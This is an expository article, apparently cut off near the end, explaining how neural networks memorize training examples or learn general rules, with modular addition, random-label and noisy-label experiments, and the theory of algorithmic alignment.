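# Lookup-table solutions and general rules in neural networks, and how each behaves on unseen inputs

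## What separates a lookup table from a general rule

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable constants, called weights. It takes an input, such as a photograph or a pair of numbers, and computes an output, such as a label or a sum. A training program sets the weights by repeatedly running the network on examples with known answers, measuring how far its outputs are from those answers, and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A network can fit its examples in two ways. It can store an answer for each one, as a printed multiplication table does, or it can acquire a procedure that produces those answers and also produces answers for inputs outside the examples. The two give the same outputs on the examples but differ on new inputs, which are usually the reason for building the network.

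### Training scores and held-out tests

The examples with known answers make up the training set. For each example a loss function turns the network's error into a number, close to zero when the output is right and larger the further off it is. The training loss is the average over the set. If the losses on the $n$ training examples are $\ell_1, \ell_2, \dots, \ell_n$, it is

$$\frac{\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_n}{n}$$

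which Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, call the empirical training risk. Training pushes this number down. To find out what the network does beyond the training set, researchers put some examples aside before training starts and check the network on them afterwards. Those examples are the held-out test set.

Testing on unseen inputs is necessary because a network can get a perfect training score without learning a general rule. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. A frog might now be labelled a truck or a ship, so the images no longer predicted the labels. An image-recognition network called Inception, with about 1.6 million weights, still reached 100%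 accuracy on the scrambled training set, with the same training settings as before. On test photographs it scored 9.78%, roughly what guessing among ten classes gives. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training, but it then classified between 86% and 89% of the test photographs correctly, depending on the settings. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels. Zhang and colleagues also showed that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can reproduce any labels on $n$ examples of $d$ numbers each.

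Random labels follow no rule, so a network that fits them must have stored them in some form. A perfect training score therefore doesn't show that a network has learned a rule. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that the experiment undercuts an older account, in which networks do well on new data because they are too simple to fit anything except a real pattern. The experiment doesn't show that networks merely store their answers when the labels are real, and test scores on real labels suggest that they do more than that.

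### Three ways to fit fifteen sums

Addition modulo 5 is an example small enough to work by hand. You add two numbers from 0 to 4 and keep the remainder after dividing by 5, so 1 + 2 gives 3, while 3 + 4 gives 2 because 7 leaves a remainder of 2. There are 25 possible pairs. Suppose the training set consists of the 15 pairs whose ordinary sum is at most 4, and someone then tests the network on (2,4).

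A table of 15 stored answers has no entry for (2,4). A network that has learned only the table still computes an output for that pair, but nothing it has learned determines what the output is. The rule "add, then take the remainder" gives 1, which is correct. The rule "add, but never exceed 4" also gives a definite answer, 4, and it matches all 15 training answers because none of those sums exceeds 4. But it is wrong on all ten remaining pairs. Their ordinary sums run from 5 to 8, so the correct answers run from 0 to 3, while the capped rule always gives 4.

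All three solutions have a perfect training score, so we can't tell from the score whether a trained network learned a rule or, if it did, which rule. These are separate questions, and much confusion comes from treating an answer to the first as an answer to the second.

The 15 training pairs are an unlucky choice because none of them wraps around the modulus. According to *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026), networks learn ordinary addition easily, and wrapping is what makes modular addition difficult. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, uses a version of the example with only three training pairs, but two of them wrap, since (1,4) gives 0 and (3,4) gives 2. Either one rules out the capped rule. A random choice of 15 pairs out of 25 would almost certainly include a pair that wraps, as the chance of missing all ten is about one in 3.3 million.

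More data does not eliminate every competing solution. The rule "take the remainder, except that (2,4) gives 3" fits any training set that lacks (2,4), including one with the other 24 pairs. Most people would reject this rule as contrived, but explaining why requires some measure of how complicated a solution is.

### Shared computation and description length

A *lookup-table solution* fits the training data by storing each input's answer separately, so nothing learned determines the answer to a new input. A *general rule* is one computation, shared by all inputs, that produces the training answers and also gives answers for unseen inputs. Changing one table entry changes one answer, while changing the 5 in "divide by 5 and keep the remainder" to a 3 changes answers all over the grid. "General" describes the range of inputs a rule covers, so the capped rule is general even though it is wrong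 on ten pairs.

The two also differ in how many bits it takes to write them down. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) gives the size of a table as $mb$ bits, for $m$ entries of $b$ bits each. An answer modulo 5 has five possible values and takes about 2.3 bits, so the 15 training answers take about 35 bits and the full grid about 58. With a modulus of 113, which is common in experiments, there are 12,769 pairs at about 6.8 bits each, so the table takes about 87,000 bits, 1,500 times as many as the full modulus-5 grid. The written rule barely changes, with "113" in place of "5".

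What counts here is growth. Thirty-five bits is less than five characters of ordinary text, so for the 15 sums the table is actually shorter than any English statement of the rule. The rule wins only once there is enough data to spread its cost over. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, puts this in terms of minimum description length, a standard way of trading the simplicity of a hypothesis against its fit. A hypothesis $H$ captures a pattern in the data $D$ only if

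$$L(H) + L(D \mid H) < L(D)$$

that is, if stating the hypothesis, plus whatever it leaves unexplained, takes fewer bits than listing the data outright. A table saves nothing, because it *is* the list. The contrived rule about (2,4) pays for its exception in extra bits. A rule with many exceptions pays for each of them, and one with an exception for every input has become a table. So the two solution types are ends of a range, and Freeborn expects most real systems to sit somewhere between them, with pockets of memorization alongside real patterns.

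On a finite set of inputs, any rule can also be written as a table. A table of all 25 sums modulo 5 agrees with the rule everywhere, so no test of outputs could distinguish them. Ned Block's imaginary machine, known as Blockhead, extends this to conversation by looking up a stored reply to everything anyone could have typed so far. Choi calculates that for conversations of 100 words, with a vocabulary of 10,000, it would need $10^{400}$ entries, while the observable universe has roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. A complete table is therefore physically impossible for open-ended tasks, though one for modular addition would fit easily. The difference between a table and a rule has to lie in how the system produces its answers, and in behavior it shows only on inputs left out of training.

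Description length is also harder to apply to a trained network than in theory. Choi takes a network's description length to be the total size of its weights, but two networks of the same shape have the same number of weights, even if one has learned a lookup table and the other a general rule. Distinguishing them requires testing them on held-out inputs or examining what their weights compute.

### Kinds of new input

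A held-out input is *in-distribution* (ID) if it comes from the same source as the training data, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it comes from a source that differs in a stated way. The pair (2,4) can be either, depending on how the training pairs are chosen. If they are a random selection from the grid, the remaining pairs are in-distribution; Zhao describes them as missing entries of a finite table, with no shift between training and test. If the training pairs are the 15 with sums up to 4, then (2,4) is out-of-distribution because its sum is larger than any in the training data.

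The distinction matters because classical statistical learning theory assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) gives a clear example of when this assumption fails. If a model is trained on sequences of up to 16 items, a sequence of 100 items falls outside the training distribution, and the theory's guarantees no longer apply.

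Some shifts introduce new values. Freeborn recounts an experiment in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus trained a small network to copy its input, using only even numbers. The network copied nearby even numbers correctly but gave nonsense for odd ones.

*Longer inputs* are another common shift. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) tests them on a task of evaluating expressions step by step. The models were trained only on computations below a fixed length, then tested on held-out computations below that length (in-distribution) and on longer ones (out-of-distribution). One model wrote all its steps in one continuous text, while the other handed parts of the problem to fresh copies of itself. Both were nearly perfect on the in-distribution test, so that test did not reveal how they would differ on longer computations. On those, the first model got sharply worse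 as length increased, while the second stayed accurate over most of the range.

In a test of *new combinations*, every part is familiar and only the arrangement is new. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) requires that no sequence of operations appear in both training and testing. Zhao and colleagues ran a small version with two operations on strings of letters. One moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and the other rotates the string by one position. Applying two operations in a row, allowing repeats, gives four possible sequences. Models trained on three of these sequences got the full worked answer right 0.01% of the time on the fourth, against 100% on the sequences they had trained on. These models were trained from scratch only on such strings, so the result is weak evidence about large language models with broad training.

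### Modular addition as a test task

Much of the research on tables and rules uses modular addition, which He, Wang and colleagues call the canonical problem of its kind in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026). The correct rule is known, and there are few enough input pairs to check every answer. Power and colleagues at OpenAI set the pattern in 2022 by training on a random half of the pairs for addition modulo 97, and *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) follows the same setup. Because the half is random, the remaining pairs provide an in-distribution test. This is a good way to check whether a network has found a rule, but it is much less useful for predicting how a rule learned from a skewed sample would perform.

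Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 30% of the pairs modulo 113. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, while test accuracy stayed low. Test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. This delayed rise is called grokking.

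A held-out pair may be less new than it looks, since $a + b$ equals $b + a$. In one set of runs with modulus 61 in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026), about a third of the 2,494 held-out pairs had their mirror image in the training set. He et al. found that their network, in its memorizing phase, got such pairs right and all other held-out pairs wrong. Their network first adds its representations of the two numbers, so it cannot distinguish (3,4) from (4,3). Because this builds in the part of the rule that says order doesn't matter, the memorized solution is not quite a literal lookup table.

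Once such a network has found the rule, it computes it in a way few people would have guessed: it represents numbers as angles that add. Modulo 5, each step is a fifth of a full turn, or 72 degrees. Then 2 becomes 144 degrees, 4 becomes 288, and together they make 432, which is one full turn plus 72 degrees, so the answer is 1. The circle takes care of the remainder. Nanda and colleagues found their network doing this with sines and cosines. It gives each candidate answer $c$ a score built from terms of the form

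$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

which peak when $c$ is the correct remainder. A single term separates the candidates poorly (with $k = 1$, the neighbors of the right answer score 0.998 against its 1), so the network adds up five, each with a different frequency $k$, and their peaks coincide only at the right answer. When the researchers removed these five frequencies from the network's computation, accuracy fell to chance. When they removed all the others instead, performance improved slightly. The same five frequencies serve all 12,769 pairs, including the 70% that were never in the training set.

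## How memorized answers affect predictions on unseen inputs

A network trained on random labels has no rule to find, but it still outputs a label for every new image. By the definition of a lookup-table solution, nothing the network has learned determines that label, so the obvious candidate is the random initial values of its weights. Researchers can test this by training several networks on the same examples from different initial weights. If the stored answers determine the labels instead, the networks should agree on new images.

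### Networks that can only memorize

In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained three groups of 20 image classifiers, each group on a different version of the 50,000-image CIFAR-10 training set. The first group had the real photographs with their true labels. The second had the real photographs with random labels, which were the same for all 20 networks. The third had random pixels in place of the photographs, so neither the inputs nor the labels had any structure. Within each group, the networks differed only in their starting weights.

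Such a network outputs ten probabilities, one per class. The entropy $H$ of these probabilities measures how spread out they are: it is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all ten are equal. Attri and Guth measured disagreement among $M$ networks with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$D = H\left(\frac{p_1 + \dots + p_M}{M}\right) - \frac{H(p_1) + \dots + H(p_M)}{M}$$

where $p_1$ to $p_M$ are the probabilities that the networks give for the same image. The first term is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, and the second is the average of the separate entropies. If all 20 networks are certain of "frog", both terms are zero. If all 20 are completely unsure, both terms are at their maximum and cancel out. The divergence is large only when the networks are individually confident and favor different classes.

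Networks trained on true labels disagreed little throughout training, on both training and test images. Networks trained on random labels eventually agreed almost perfectly on the training images, but on test images they grew more confident and disagreed more as training went on, while their accuracy stayed near chance. Across different starting weights, the predictions for a given test photograph were spread evenly over all ten classes. With random pixels, the disagreement came close to what 20 equally confident networks would show if each picked a class at random.

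This rules out the possibility that all 20 memorizing networks give a new image the label of the most similar training image, using the same measure of similarity. If they did, they would all output the same label. Each network could still use its own measure, inherited from its starting weights.

Disagreement between separately trained networks is a useful warning sign because checking for it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Jiang and colleagues (2022), cited by Attri and Guth, found that this disagreement closely tracks the networks' error rate on new data. But disagreement is a much more useful sign than agreement. Confident disagreement means that the training data did not determine the answer, while agreement means only that the data and the network's design together determined one, which may be wrong. For example, twenty networks that had all learned "add, but never exceed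 4" would give the same wrong answer for (2,4).

So on new inputs these networks behave as a lookup table would. During training they do not. Filling in one row of a table takes the same effort however many other rows there are. Attri and Guth counted how often training had to present each example before the network had memorized it. Each pass through the data presents every example once, so they trained on sets of 3,125 to 50,000 images and recorded the number of passes, $t_{95}$, needed to reach 95% training accuracy. For $n$ examples, the results fit

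$$t_{95}(n) = a + \frac{b}{n}$$

With the same training settings for all set sizes, $a$ was about 10.3 for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels, while $b$ was nearly the same for all three, between 72,000 and 78,000. For random labels, this works out to about 59 presentations per example with 3,125 images and about 36 with 50,000. Memorizing each example took fewer presentations as the set grew, even though no label carried any information about another.

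Multiplying the formula by $n$ gives the total number of presentations, $an + b$, which suggests a possible explanation. The total looks like a fixed number of presentations per example plus a one-off start-up phase of about 75,000. The networks updated their weights after every 108 images, so the start-up phase comes to roughly 700 updates. Such a phase could plausibly be about as long for photographs as for noise. This is only an interpretation of the fit, and Attri and Guth did not identify the mechanism. They offer the formula as a compact description of single training runs, some of which were irregular. When they increased the number of images per update along with the size of the set, the benefit weakened, and for random pixels it disappeared in the larger sets. That fits a start-up phase measured in updates, since larger batches mean fewer updates per pass.

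### Why stored facts are hard to explain step by step

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind tried to find out how a memorizing network retrieves an answer if it isn't a literal table. They studied Pythia 2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion weights that can name the sports of 1,500 real athletes. They disabled parts of the network to see how its output changed, a method called ablation, and narrowed the lookup to five layers with about 50,000 neurons (units that each compute one number from the outputs of the layer before). They could not explain how those layers produced the right sport. In the fourth post of their series on the project, they argue that this failure should have been expected.

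The team argues that an explanation of this kind must break a computation into steps with meaningful intermediate results, such as the angles in modular addition. A meaningful intermediate result is a property that many inputs share and that helps determine the answer, which the team calls a macrofeature. A task of pure memorization has no relevant macrofeatures, because anyone who found one could use it to predict answers for unseen inputs, and then the task would not be pure memorization. For example, many athletes are called George, but the name helps little in predicting their sport. The only relevant features are microfeatures, which pick out single examples, such as "is LeBron James".

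We can write any neuron as a weighted sum of microfeatures, such as 3 × "is LeBron James" + 1 × "is Aaron Judge", with a term for each athlete. This description is exact but explains almost nothing, because it only lists the neuron's outputs. On this view, the network is a sum of thousands of lookup tables, which training has adjusted until the total is highest for the correct sport.

On a finite set of inputs, a network that has learned a rule can also be described by listing the inputs that activate each neuron, but a shorter description exists too. For example, the list for one neuron in an image classifier might be replaced by "there is a vertical edge on the left". This applies the earlier comparison of description lengths to single neurons.

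Few real facts require pure memorization. For example, the last part of an athlete's name is enough to predict the sport better than chance. English plurals mostly take an "s", but speakers have to memorize exceptions such as "children". Google DeepMind calls such cases "memorisation with rules of thumb" and expects researchers to be able to explain the rules of thumb, but not the rest.

*Learning and Memorization* (2018) describes a learning system built entirely from lookup tables. A single table indexed by the whole image is useless for new images, because they match none of its rows. The system instead used layers of small tables, each indexed by only a few values from the layer below. A table indexed by eight yes-or-no values, for example, has only 256 rows. Thousands of training images share those rows, and a new image usually matches a row already filled during training. The layered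 tables scored well above chance on new images in several tasks built from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They could also memorize random data, although real data was easier.

A system that stores answers can therefore still generalize if it stores them under fragments that new inputs share, rather than under whole inputs. The layered system is made of tables, but it doesn't store an answer for any individual image, so it is not a lookup-table solution in the sense used here.

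### Fitting a rule and its exceptions together

Most real data calls for both kinds of learning. A language model has to learn that English past tenses end in "-ed" and also that "go" becomes "went". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, reduced this situation to a mathematical model simple enough to solve. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers, and a hidden list of $d$ weights, $w_\star$, defines the rule. The label of each training example is

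$$y = \begin{cases} \operatorname{sign}\left(\dfrac{w_\star \cdot x}{\sqrt{d}}\right) & \text{with probability } 1-\varepsilon \\[2ex] +1 \text{ or } -1 \text{ at random} & \text{with probability } \varepsilon \end{cases}$$

The random labels are the "facts", and nothing in the training data marks which labels are facts and which follow the rule. Farné and colleagues score a trained network on the share of new inputs where it departs from the rule and the share of facts in the training set that it gets wrong. The facts are just like label noise during training, but the scoring is unusual because it counts ignoring them as a failure.

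A linear classifier has the same form as the rule, but it cannot do well on both the rule and the facts. With a perfect copy of $w_\star$, it would get half the facts wrong, and adjusting its weights to fit them makes it less accurate on the rule. Regularization, a penalty on large weights, controls this tradeoff. A weak penalty gives lower error on the facts and a moderate one gives lower error on the rule, but no setting makes both errors low.

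Spare capacity changes the picture. Farné and colleagues analyzed kernel regression, which in this setting behaves like an extremely wide network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. It computes its output for a new input by adding up a contribution from every training example, weighted by a similarity function $K(\rho)$. Here $\rho$ is the overlap between the two inputs, which is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For their purposes, all the similarity functions they studied are equivalent to

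$$K(\rho) = \mu_1^2\,\rho + \mu_\star^2\,\rho^2$$

When each input has 10,000 numbers, two random inputs typically overlap by about 0.01, so the squared term is about 0.0001 between different inputs and 1 between an input and itself. The network can use this term to change its answer for one training example while hardly changing its answers for other inputs. The squared term is in effect a lookup table added to the rule, which the linear term carries.

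How well the two get along depends on their relative strength, which the model expresses as an angle, $\gamma = \arctan(\mu_1/\mu_\star)$. When training minimizes the squared error, the best angle is

$$\gamma_{\text{opt}} = \arctan\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1\right)^{-1/2}\right]$$

The best angle is about 46 degrees when a tenth of the labels are facts, and about 24 degrees when half of them are. At that angle and with almost no regularization, the network stores every fact and also learns the rule as well as any of these kernels can with this loss. With a larger angle, it can do equally well on new inputs, but only if the regularization is strong enough to make it lose some facts. With a smaller angle, it keeps the facts but learns the rule less accurately. Under the hinge loss, another common loss, no single angle is exactly optimal for both storing facts and learning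 the rule.

Memorizing the facts still slows improvement on new inputs. For a fixed share of facts, kernel regression needs about four times as much data to halve its error on new inputs, while an ideal learner that learned only the rule would need twice as much. Whether any network can match the ideal rate while memorizing the facts is an open question.

Farné and colleagues also tried trained image networks. They labelled cats +1 and dogs −1, and gave random labels to 1,228 photographs of automobiles in a training set of 6,144. After training, they froze every layer except the last and refitted that layer with penalties of different strengths. With a random two-layer network, the version that did best on new cats and dogs no longer reproduced a substantial share of the automobile labels. With a trained four-layer network, the best version still reproduced all of them. They avoid attributing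 the difference to depth. This is a fairly easy case because all the exceptions are automobiles and none of the test images are, so a network can stop the exceptions from interfering with the rule just by recognizing cars.

### One exception that spoils other answers

Exceptions cause more trouble when they involve the same items as the rule. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, studied this with rankings. A model learns that item 1 beats item 2, item 2 beats item 3, and so on up to item 9, then has to predict the winner of unseen pairs, such as 3 against 7. Cheng and Lippl added one exception, that item 6 beats item 4. Since 4 beats 5 and 5 beats 6, the three items form a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors.

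For a kernel model they could solve the result exactly. The model learns a rank $r$ for each item. For a new pair of items $j$ and $k$ it outputs $r_j - r_k$, and a positive number means that $j$ wins. For a pair from the training set it outputs

$$m\,y_{jk} + (1-m)(r_j - r_k), \qquad m = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + 1/c}$$

where $y_{jk}$ is the training answer, 1 or −1. The number $m$ is the weight on memory. It depends on $\alpha$, which measures how far the model represents a pair as a single unit instead of two separate items, and on $c$, which gets smaller as regularization gets stronger. At $\alpha = 0$ the model has only the ranking and cannot store the exception, while at $\alpha = 1$ it is a pure lookup table. An ordinary network with one hidden layer has an $\alpha$ of about 0.15.

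The stored answers contribute nothing to the output for a new pair, but the exception still harms predictions there by changing the ranks. The penalty on large weights favors ranks close to zero, and the loop makes such ranks possible. The ranks fall over the first items, climb through the loop, and fall again over the last items, which pushes the early items down and the late ones up. If the climb is steep enough, item 7 ranks above item 3 and the model gets that pair wrong every time. Without the exception, the model never makes this kind of mistake (unless $\alpha = 1$, where it cannot generalize at all).

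Stronger regularization makes the climb steeper, even though regularization is a standard way to improve performance on new data. Once there is a loop, it no longer follows logically that 3 beats 7, but Cheng and Lippl treat that as the sensible default. They tested this default on poker hands, whose head-to-head odds contain real loops, and it was usually right.

Cheng and Lippl then fine-tuned small language models, with one to four billion weights, on the same kind of ranking, using sports teams and poker hands as the items. The models generalized well when the training data contained no exception to the ranking. When the data included an exception, the models stayed broadly above chance on new pairs from the same side of the loop. Results on pairs that spanned the loop were inconsistent, and some models scored below 50%. When Cheng and Lippl retrained only the last layer and strengthened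 the regularization, the models eventually got the comparison of items 3 and 7 systematically wrong, as the theory predicts.

### How networks store wrong answers on top of a rule

In these models, a rule part and a memory part add together. In trained transformers, the two parts are more entangled. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small transformers from scratch on sums of four-digit numbers, with 5% of the training answers replaced by wrong ones. The trained networks reproduced the wrong answers and still got new sums right.

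At first, a network gave the correct answers to nearly all the mislabelled sums, although it was never trained on those answers. It later switched to the wrong answers it had been trained on. After the switch, Du and colleagues passed the network's intermediate state directly through the output step to see what it would have answered at that point. One layer before the end, this gave the correct first digit for about 50% of the mislabelled sums and the memorized digit for about 10%. At the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. So the network appears to do the addition first and then overwrite the result with the memorized answer.

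Du and colleagues found a similar dependence in questions that chain two facts, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To answer correctly, a network has to work out that the mentor is Drew and then find Drew's crush. It could produce a memorized wrong answer without identifying Drew, by linking the question directly to the answer. Yet when they erased the mentor's identity from the intermediate state, the network also became worse at producing memorized answers, though less so than correct ones. Ablating important attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text, usually weakened the memorized answers without destroying them. A table with one key per entry would have failed completely. Du and colleagues conclude that each memory is spread over several parts of the input and several intermediate results.

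The change can be small. In one example, the training data gave 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, which is 7564. The neuron that mattered most for this error normally responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. After memorization it generally still did, but its output for this one sum had dropped from 2.07 to 0.18. When the researchers restored the higher-layer neuron outputs from before memorization, the network lost most of its ability to produce the wrong answers and still got new sums right. An error stored as a change at one input doesn't affect the answers to nearby inputs, which helps to explain why a few wrong labels do so little damage. Du and colleagues tested only up to 10% noise and expect generalization to collapse eventually as noise increases.

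In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on half of all pairs in addition modulo 113, with up to 80% of the training answers wrong. At 80%, the training set has about 1,300 correct answers and 5,100 wrong ones. The networks did poorly on new pairs, but their weights still contained the regular waves of the angle-based solution. For each hidden neuron, Liu and Lu kept the strongest frequency and deleted the others. The filtered network was nearly perfect on new pairs. A second network, made from the deleted frequencies, largely reproduced the wrong labels and was of little use on new pairs. The original network had learned the rule, but its memorized errors distorted its outputs on new pairs.

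Using the filter requires knowing in advance that the rule takes the form of waves. Liu and Lu also tried to separate the rule from the memorized answers by selecting whole neurons, but this helped far less, including when they used a score that assumes nothing about the task. The rule seems to be spread across neurons that also store noise. Separating by frequency is not exact either, because the outputs of the two parts do not add up to the output of the original network. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to remove memorized errors from a language model, since nobody knows what form most of its rules take.

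Du and colleagues' networks learned the rule before they memorized the errors, whereas Liu and Lu's networks fitted wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones early in training. Liu and Lu link this to their use of the whole training set for every update, which can make a mislabelled example affect the weights more than a correctly labelled one. Networks therefore do not always learn the rule before the exceptions, and grokking is another counterexample.

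### When memorizing hurts and when it helps

Networks that memorize many wrong labels do worse on new data, but Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, found that much of the damage lies in the final readout. They trained image networks on partly random labels, then replaced the networks' own outputs with a simple classifier built on an intermediate layer. For each class, the classifier finds the main directions in which that layer's outputs vary over the training images, and it assigns a new image to the class whose directions fit best. It used only the corrupted labels that the network had trained on.

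With 80% of the MNIST labels redrawn at random, the network scored 34% on test images, while the simple classifier scored more than 80%. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the network scored 25% and the simple classifier about 75%. Other simple classifiers did about as well.

When 80% of the labels are redrawn at random from ten classes, some redrawn labels happen to be right, so 28% of the images in each class have their true label and 8% have each of the nine wrong ones. The true label is still by far the most common, so a classifier too simple to store individual images can recover it by averaging. The MNIST network had also learned this pattern earlier in training, and it would have scored over 90% if training had stopped at its best point. Fitting the individual wrong labels afterwards ruined its output.

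Ketha and Ramaswamy also built the same classifier with the true labels. It reached 95% accuracy on test images, even for an MNIST network trained on completely random labels. This is weaker evidence about what the network had learned, because the classifier used the true labels and MNIST digits are easy to tell apart even from raw pixels. But it shows that memorizing random labels had not destroyed the information needed to recognize digits.

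In most of these experiments, the memorized items were wrong or random, but memorizing rare, correct items can help a model predict unseen inputs. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2026) studies examples that each contain a few features and have a label equal to the sum of those features' values. Suppose an example labeled 12 has two common features worth 2 and 3, plus a feature that occurs nowhere else. Many other examples determine the common values, so the rare feature must be worth 7. A model that fits this label exactly has learned the rare value from a single example and can use it in any new combination, while a model that treats the label as noise has not learned it. For a linear model, Zhou and colleagues prove that the extra error from combining $t$ such rare features is roughly proportional to $\sigma^2 t$, where $\sigma^2$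 is the variance of the noise in the labels.

Zhou and colleagues tested the idea on networks that receive three images and must output the sum of their values. Most of the images were handwritten digits, but ten were characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets. Each of these characters had a value from 0 to 9 and appeared exactly once in training. Each test example contained two of them, which no training example did. They trained each network with and without weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights. Here the weight decay was strong enough to prevent full memorization.

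| How the network handled the three images | Test loss without weight decay | Test loss with weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, then added the three outputs | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Separately, then one linear layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Separately, then a two-layer network | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| All three together from the first layer | 22.97 | 23.65 |

For the network that added three outputs, weight decay raised the training loss only from 0.0004 to 0.0245 but raised the test loss sixteenfold. The network had failed to learn ten characters that each appear only once in the 32,000 training examples, so the failure hardly affected the average training loss.

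The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of memorization, since strong weight decay changes more about a network than whether it memorizes ten characters. The test also reused the training images in new combinations, so it didn't measure performance on new drawings of the same character. Zhou and colleagues add that memorizing can hurt when a rare item has the wrong label or happens to occur alongside something irrelevant.

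The network in the last row of the table also memorized its training data, reaching a training loss of 0.0023 without weight decay, but it failed on the new combinations. Memorizing the rare characters helped only in networks that process each image separately before combining the results.

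## How a network's architecture favors some rules over others

The network that failed on new combinations of images processed all three images together. A large enough network of this kind can compute the same sums as the successful ones, but the architecture, the way the network's parts connect, made this solution harder to learn.

In *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) proposed algorithmic alignment, a theory of such differences. They argue that a network learns an algorithm from few examples if each part of the network has to learn only one simple step.

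### Three networks that can represent the same functions

The theory concerns questions about a set of objects, such as which two lie farthest apart. Each object $s$ comes as a list of numbers, $X_s$. A plain feedforward network, also called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), takes all the lists joined end to end and passes them through one layer after another. A Deep Sets network runs the same small MLP on each object, adds the outputs, and runs a second small MLP on the total. A graph network runs a small MLP on every pair of objects, over several rounds:

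$$h_s^{(k)} = \sum_{t} \text{MLP}^{(k)}\left(h_s^{(k-1)},\, h_t^{(k-1)}\right)$$

Here $h_s^{(k)}$ is the network's description of object $s$ after $k$ rounds, starting from $X_s$. After the last round, the graph network adds up the descriptions, and a final small MLP turns the total into an answer. The small MLPs are the network's modules.

Xu and colleagues prove that a graph network can approximate any continuous, order-independent function of a set of objects, and that a plain MLP can reproduce any graph network. Any difference in how the architectures perform on new inputs must therefore come from what they learn from a limited number of examples.

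### Sample complexity and alignment

Suppose a function $g$ gives the right answers, the training set has $M$ examples drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and training produces the function $f$. Then $g$ is $(M, \epsilon, \delta)$-learnable if

$$\mathbb{P}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,\|f(x) - g(x)\| \le \epsilon\,\big] \ge 1 - \delta$$

The sample complexity $C(g, \epsilon, \delta)$ is the smallest $M$ for which the network's error on a new input from the same distribution is at most $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. It depends on the network and the training method as well as on $g$.

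To measure alignment, take a network with $n$ modules and look for target functions $f_1, \dots, f_n$ such that putting each one in place of its module makes the network carry out the algorithm for $g$. Then work out how many examples each module would need to learn its target. The network aligns with $g$ at the value $M$ if

$$n \cdot \max_i C(f_i, \epsilon, \delta) \le M$$

For example, if three modules have targets that take 200, 500 and 1,000 examples to learn, $M$ can be as low as 3,000. A small $M$ means good alignment. The hardest module sets the value, so one module that has to learn an entire loop makes the alignment poor, however easy the others are.

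The main theorem is that if a network aligns with $g$ at the value $M$, then $M$ examples are enough to learn $g$, with an error of order $\epsilon$ and a failure probability of order $\delta$. Better alignment means a smaller $M$, so fewer examples are guaranteed to be enough.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The researcher must train the modules one after another and give each one the correct intermediate results as labels. For a network that computes shortest routes, these labels would be the correct distances after every round. Ordinary training supplies only the final answers and adjusts all modules together. The theorem also assumes that small errors in a module's training inputs change what it learns only slightly, and that a trained module magnifies small input errors by at most a fixed factor.

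The proof follows the error from module to module. The first module receives exact inputs, so its error is at most $\epsilon$. A later module receives a slightly wrong input $\hat z$ in place of the correct $z$, and its learned function $\hat f$ differs slightly from its target $f$. Its output error satisfies

$$\|\hat f(\hat z) - f(z)\| \le L_1 \|\hat z - z\| + L_0 \max_i \|\hat z_i - z_i\| + \epsilon$$

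The $L_1$ term is the error the module passes on from its current input. The $L_0$ term arises because the module's training inputs $\hat z_i$ were also slightly wrong. $\epsilon$ is the error the module would have made with perfect inputs. If the input errors are of order $\epsilon$, so is the output error, and the same argument applies to the next module.

"Of order $\epsilon$" leaves out a factor that can grow quickly with the number of modules. If $L_0 + L_1 = 2$ and we ignore the sums between modules, the bound is $\epsilon$ after one module, $3\epsilon$ after two, $7\epsilon$ after three, and $127\epsilon$ after seven. The theorem is therefore most informative for short computations.

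### Comparing pairs of objects

Suppose each object is a single number and the task is to add up the squared differences between all pairs:

$$g(S) = \sum_{i,j} (X_i - X_j)^2$$

For wide two-layer MLPs, earlier work had bounded the sample complexity of any target that is a sum of terms $\alpha_j(\beta_j \cdot x)^{p_j}$, where each power $p_j$ is 1 or an even number. The bound is of order

$$\frac{\sum_j p_j\,|\alpha_j|\,\|\beta_j\|^{p_j} + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

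so every additional term in the target adds to the number of examples.

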